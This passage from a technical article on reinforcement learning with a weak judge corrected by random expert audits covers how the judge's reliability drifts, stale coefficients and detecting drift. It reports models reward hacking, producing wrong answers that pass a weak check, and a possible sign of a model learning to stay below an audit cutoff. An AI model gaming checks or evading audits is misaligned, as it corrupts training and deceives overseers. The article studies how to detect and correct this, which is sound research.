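where P is the share of responses that pass the weak check and C the share that are correct. With 25% cheats and 40% correct answers, ρ is about 0.60 at the start. In the last ten steps of the Countdown-Code runs with the first seed, it was:

| Training method | Cheats | Correct | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected reward | 0.8% | 38.7% | 0.98 |
| Corrected reward, divided by the standard deviation | 19.1% | 42.5% | 0.68 |
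| Random whole groups, fixed penalty | 50.1% | 40.4% | 0.27 |

The same judge therefore became nearly perfect or nearly useless depending on how the developers used its scores. The correlation can still fall under a corrected reward for harmless reasons, such as bad outputs becoming rare as the model improves.

### Old coefficients

Drift in either direction makes old values of λ and m wrong. The reward stays unbiased, but the noise grows.

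In the digit task, the model started from demonstrations of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but passed the check, and 40% failed it. If its first answers had the same mix, ρ would have been 0.53 and the best fit λ = 0.5 and m = 0, so an answer that passed the check would get a guess of 0.5. After ordinary training, ρ was about 0.01 and the best λ about 0.02. The original λ of 0.5 is then far above the harm threshold, which is twice the best value, or about 0.04.

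When a judge ends up passing everything, an outdated constant m raises the error, measured as the mean squared residual, much more than an outdated coefficient λ does. If the developers updated m but kept λ at 0.5, this error would be only about 6% higher than with audits alone, because the judge now accepts nearly everything and its score hardly varies. If they also kept m at 0, the error would rise from 0.022 to 0.25, more than eleven times as high.

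A coefficient can also stop fitting as the model improves. The 0.23 that suits Countdown-Code at 25% cheating is far too low once cheating drops to 1%. If 40% of responses are still correct, the guess of 0.43 is then wrong for nearly all passing responses, and the audit noise would be 0.65, about six times the 0.10 from the judge's raw score.

Developers can also update the judge during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) refits a reward model as training proceeds, and reports that the win rate on a summarisation task, scored by a stronger reward model, rose from 59.6% to 71.7%. Changing only the penalty for moving away from a reference model gave 67.5%, so the refitting may account for about four points of the gain.

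### How audits reveal drift

The judge's scores can't show whether the judge is still reliable. In the run with the 3-billion-parameter judge, Wang found that the judge's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Someone who saw only the acceptance rate would have thought the model was improving. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves more generally that, when a check never rejects a correct answer, the training record looks the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. No monitor can tell the two cases apart without further information about correctness.

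Random audits provide that information, and developers can recalculate λ, m and ρ from recent audits without running more. The average residual usually gives the earliest warning. It should be near zero if m and λ are up to date, and it turns negative when the judge starts to overrate outputs.

For the medical answers, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.12, so the average over 100 audits has a standard error of 0.012. If the judge began to overrate answers by 0.05, one batch would be enough to detect the change. A fall in ρ from 0.8 to 0.7 is harder to detect because it is only about two standard errors with 100 audits.

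Wang, Du and colleagues also tried auditing only responses that their judge scored much higher than a second cheap judge did. Unlike random auditing, this method can't reveal errors that both judges share, because responses below the cutoff are never audited. The audit rate also rose from the planned 5% to 8.2% as the model changed. A slight excess of responses fell just below the cutoff, which could mean that the model was learning to avoid audits. However, the difference from random auditing could be due to chance.

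### The missing experiment

No published training run appears to have varied λ in a corrected reward, or varied ρ while keeping the audits the same. Wang's experiment comes closest to varying ρ. Its 12 judge–model pairs differed widely in how well the judge initially told correct answers from wrong ones, and better judges tended to be fooled less. But the experiment had no audits, so it can't show whether a better judge makes corrected rewards less noisy or training more successful.

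Related studies leave the same gap. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares ways of using a judge and measures both the quality of its judgments and the results of training, but the training uses the judge's own rewards. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) combine a few true labels with automatically generated ones, but they choose which responses to label instead of drawing them at random.

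Countdown-Code would be convenient for this test. Developers could train one model with λ = 1 and another with a coefficient refitted from recent audits, using the same audit probability and expert scores. Any given response would have the same average reward in both runs, and only the noise would differ. If the second model solved more held-out problems, that would show that the variance reduction predicted by the formula matters in training. Developers could also vary ρ by adding random errors to the weak check.
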